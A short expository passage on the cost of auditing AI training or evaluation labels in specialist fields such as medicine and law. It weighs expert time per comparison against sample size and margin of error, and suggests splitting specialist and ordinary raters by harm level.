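In fields such as medicine and law, an audit of AI labels needs specialists who can see the sources a response relies on. Their time limits the size of the audit. The experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* took more than an hour per comparison, so 800 labels would take over 800 hours. An audit of 200 labels would be faster, but the margin of error around 75% agreement would be 6 percentage points. A developer could use specialists for categories where a mistake would do serious harm and ordinary raters for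 the rest, but should report the two groups' results separately.
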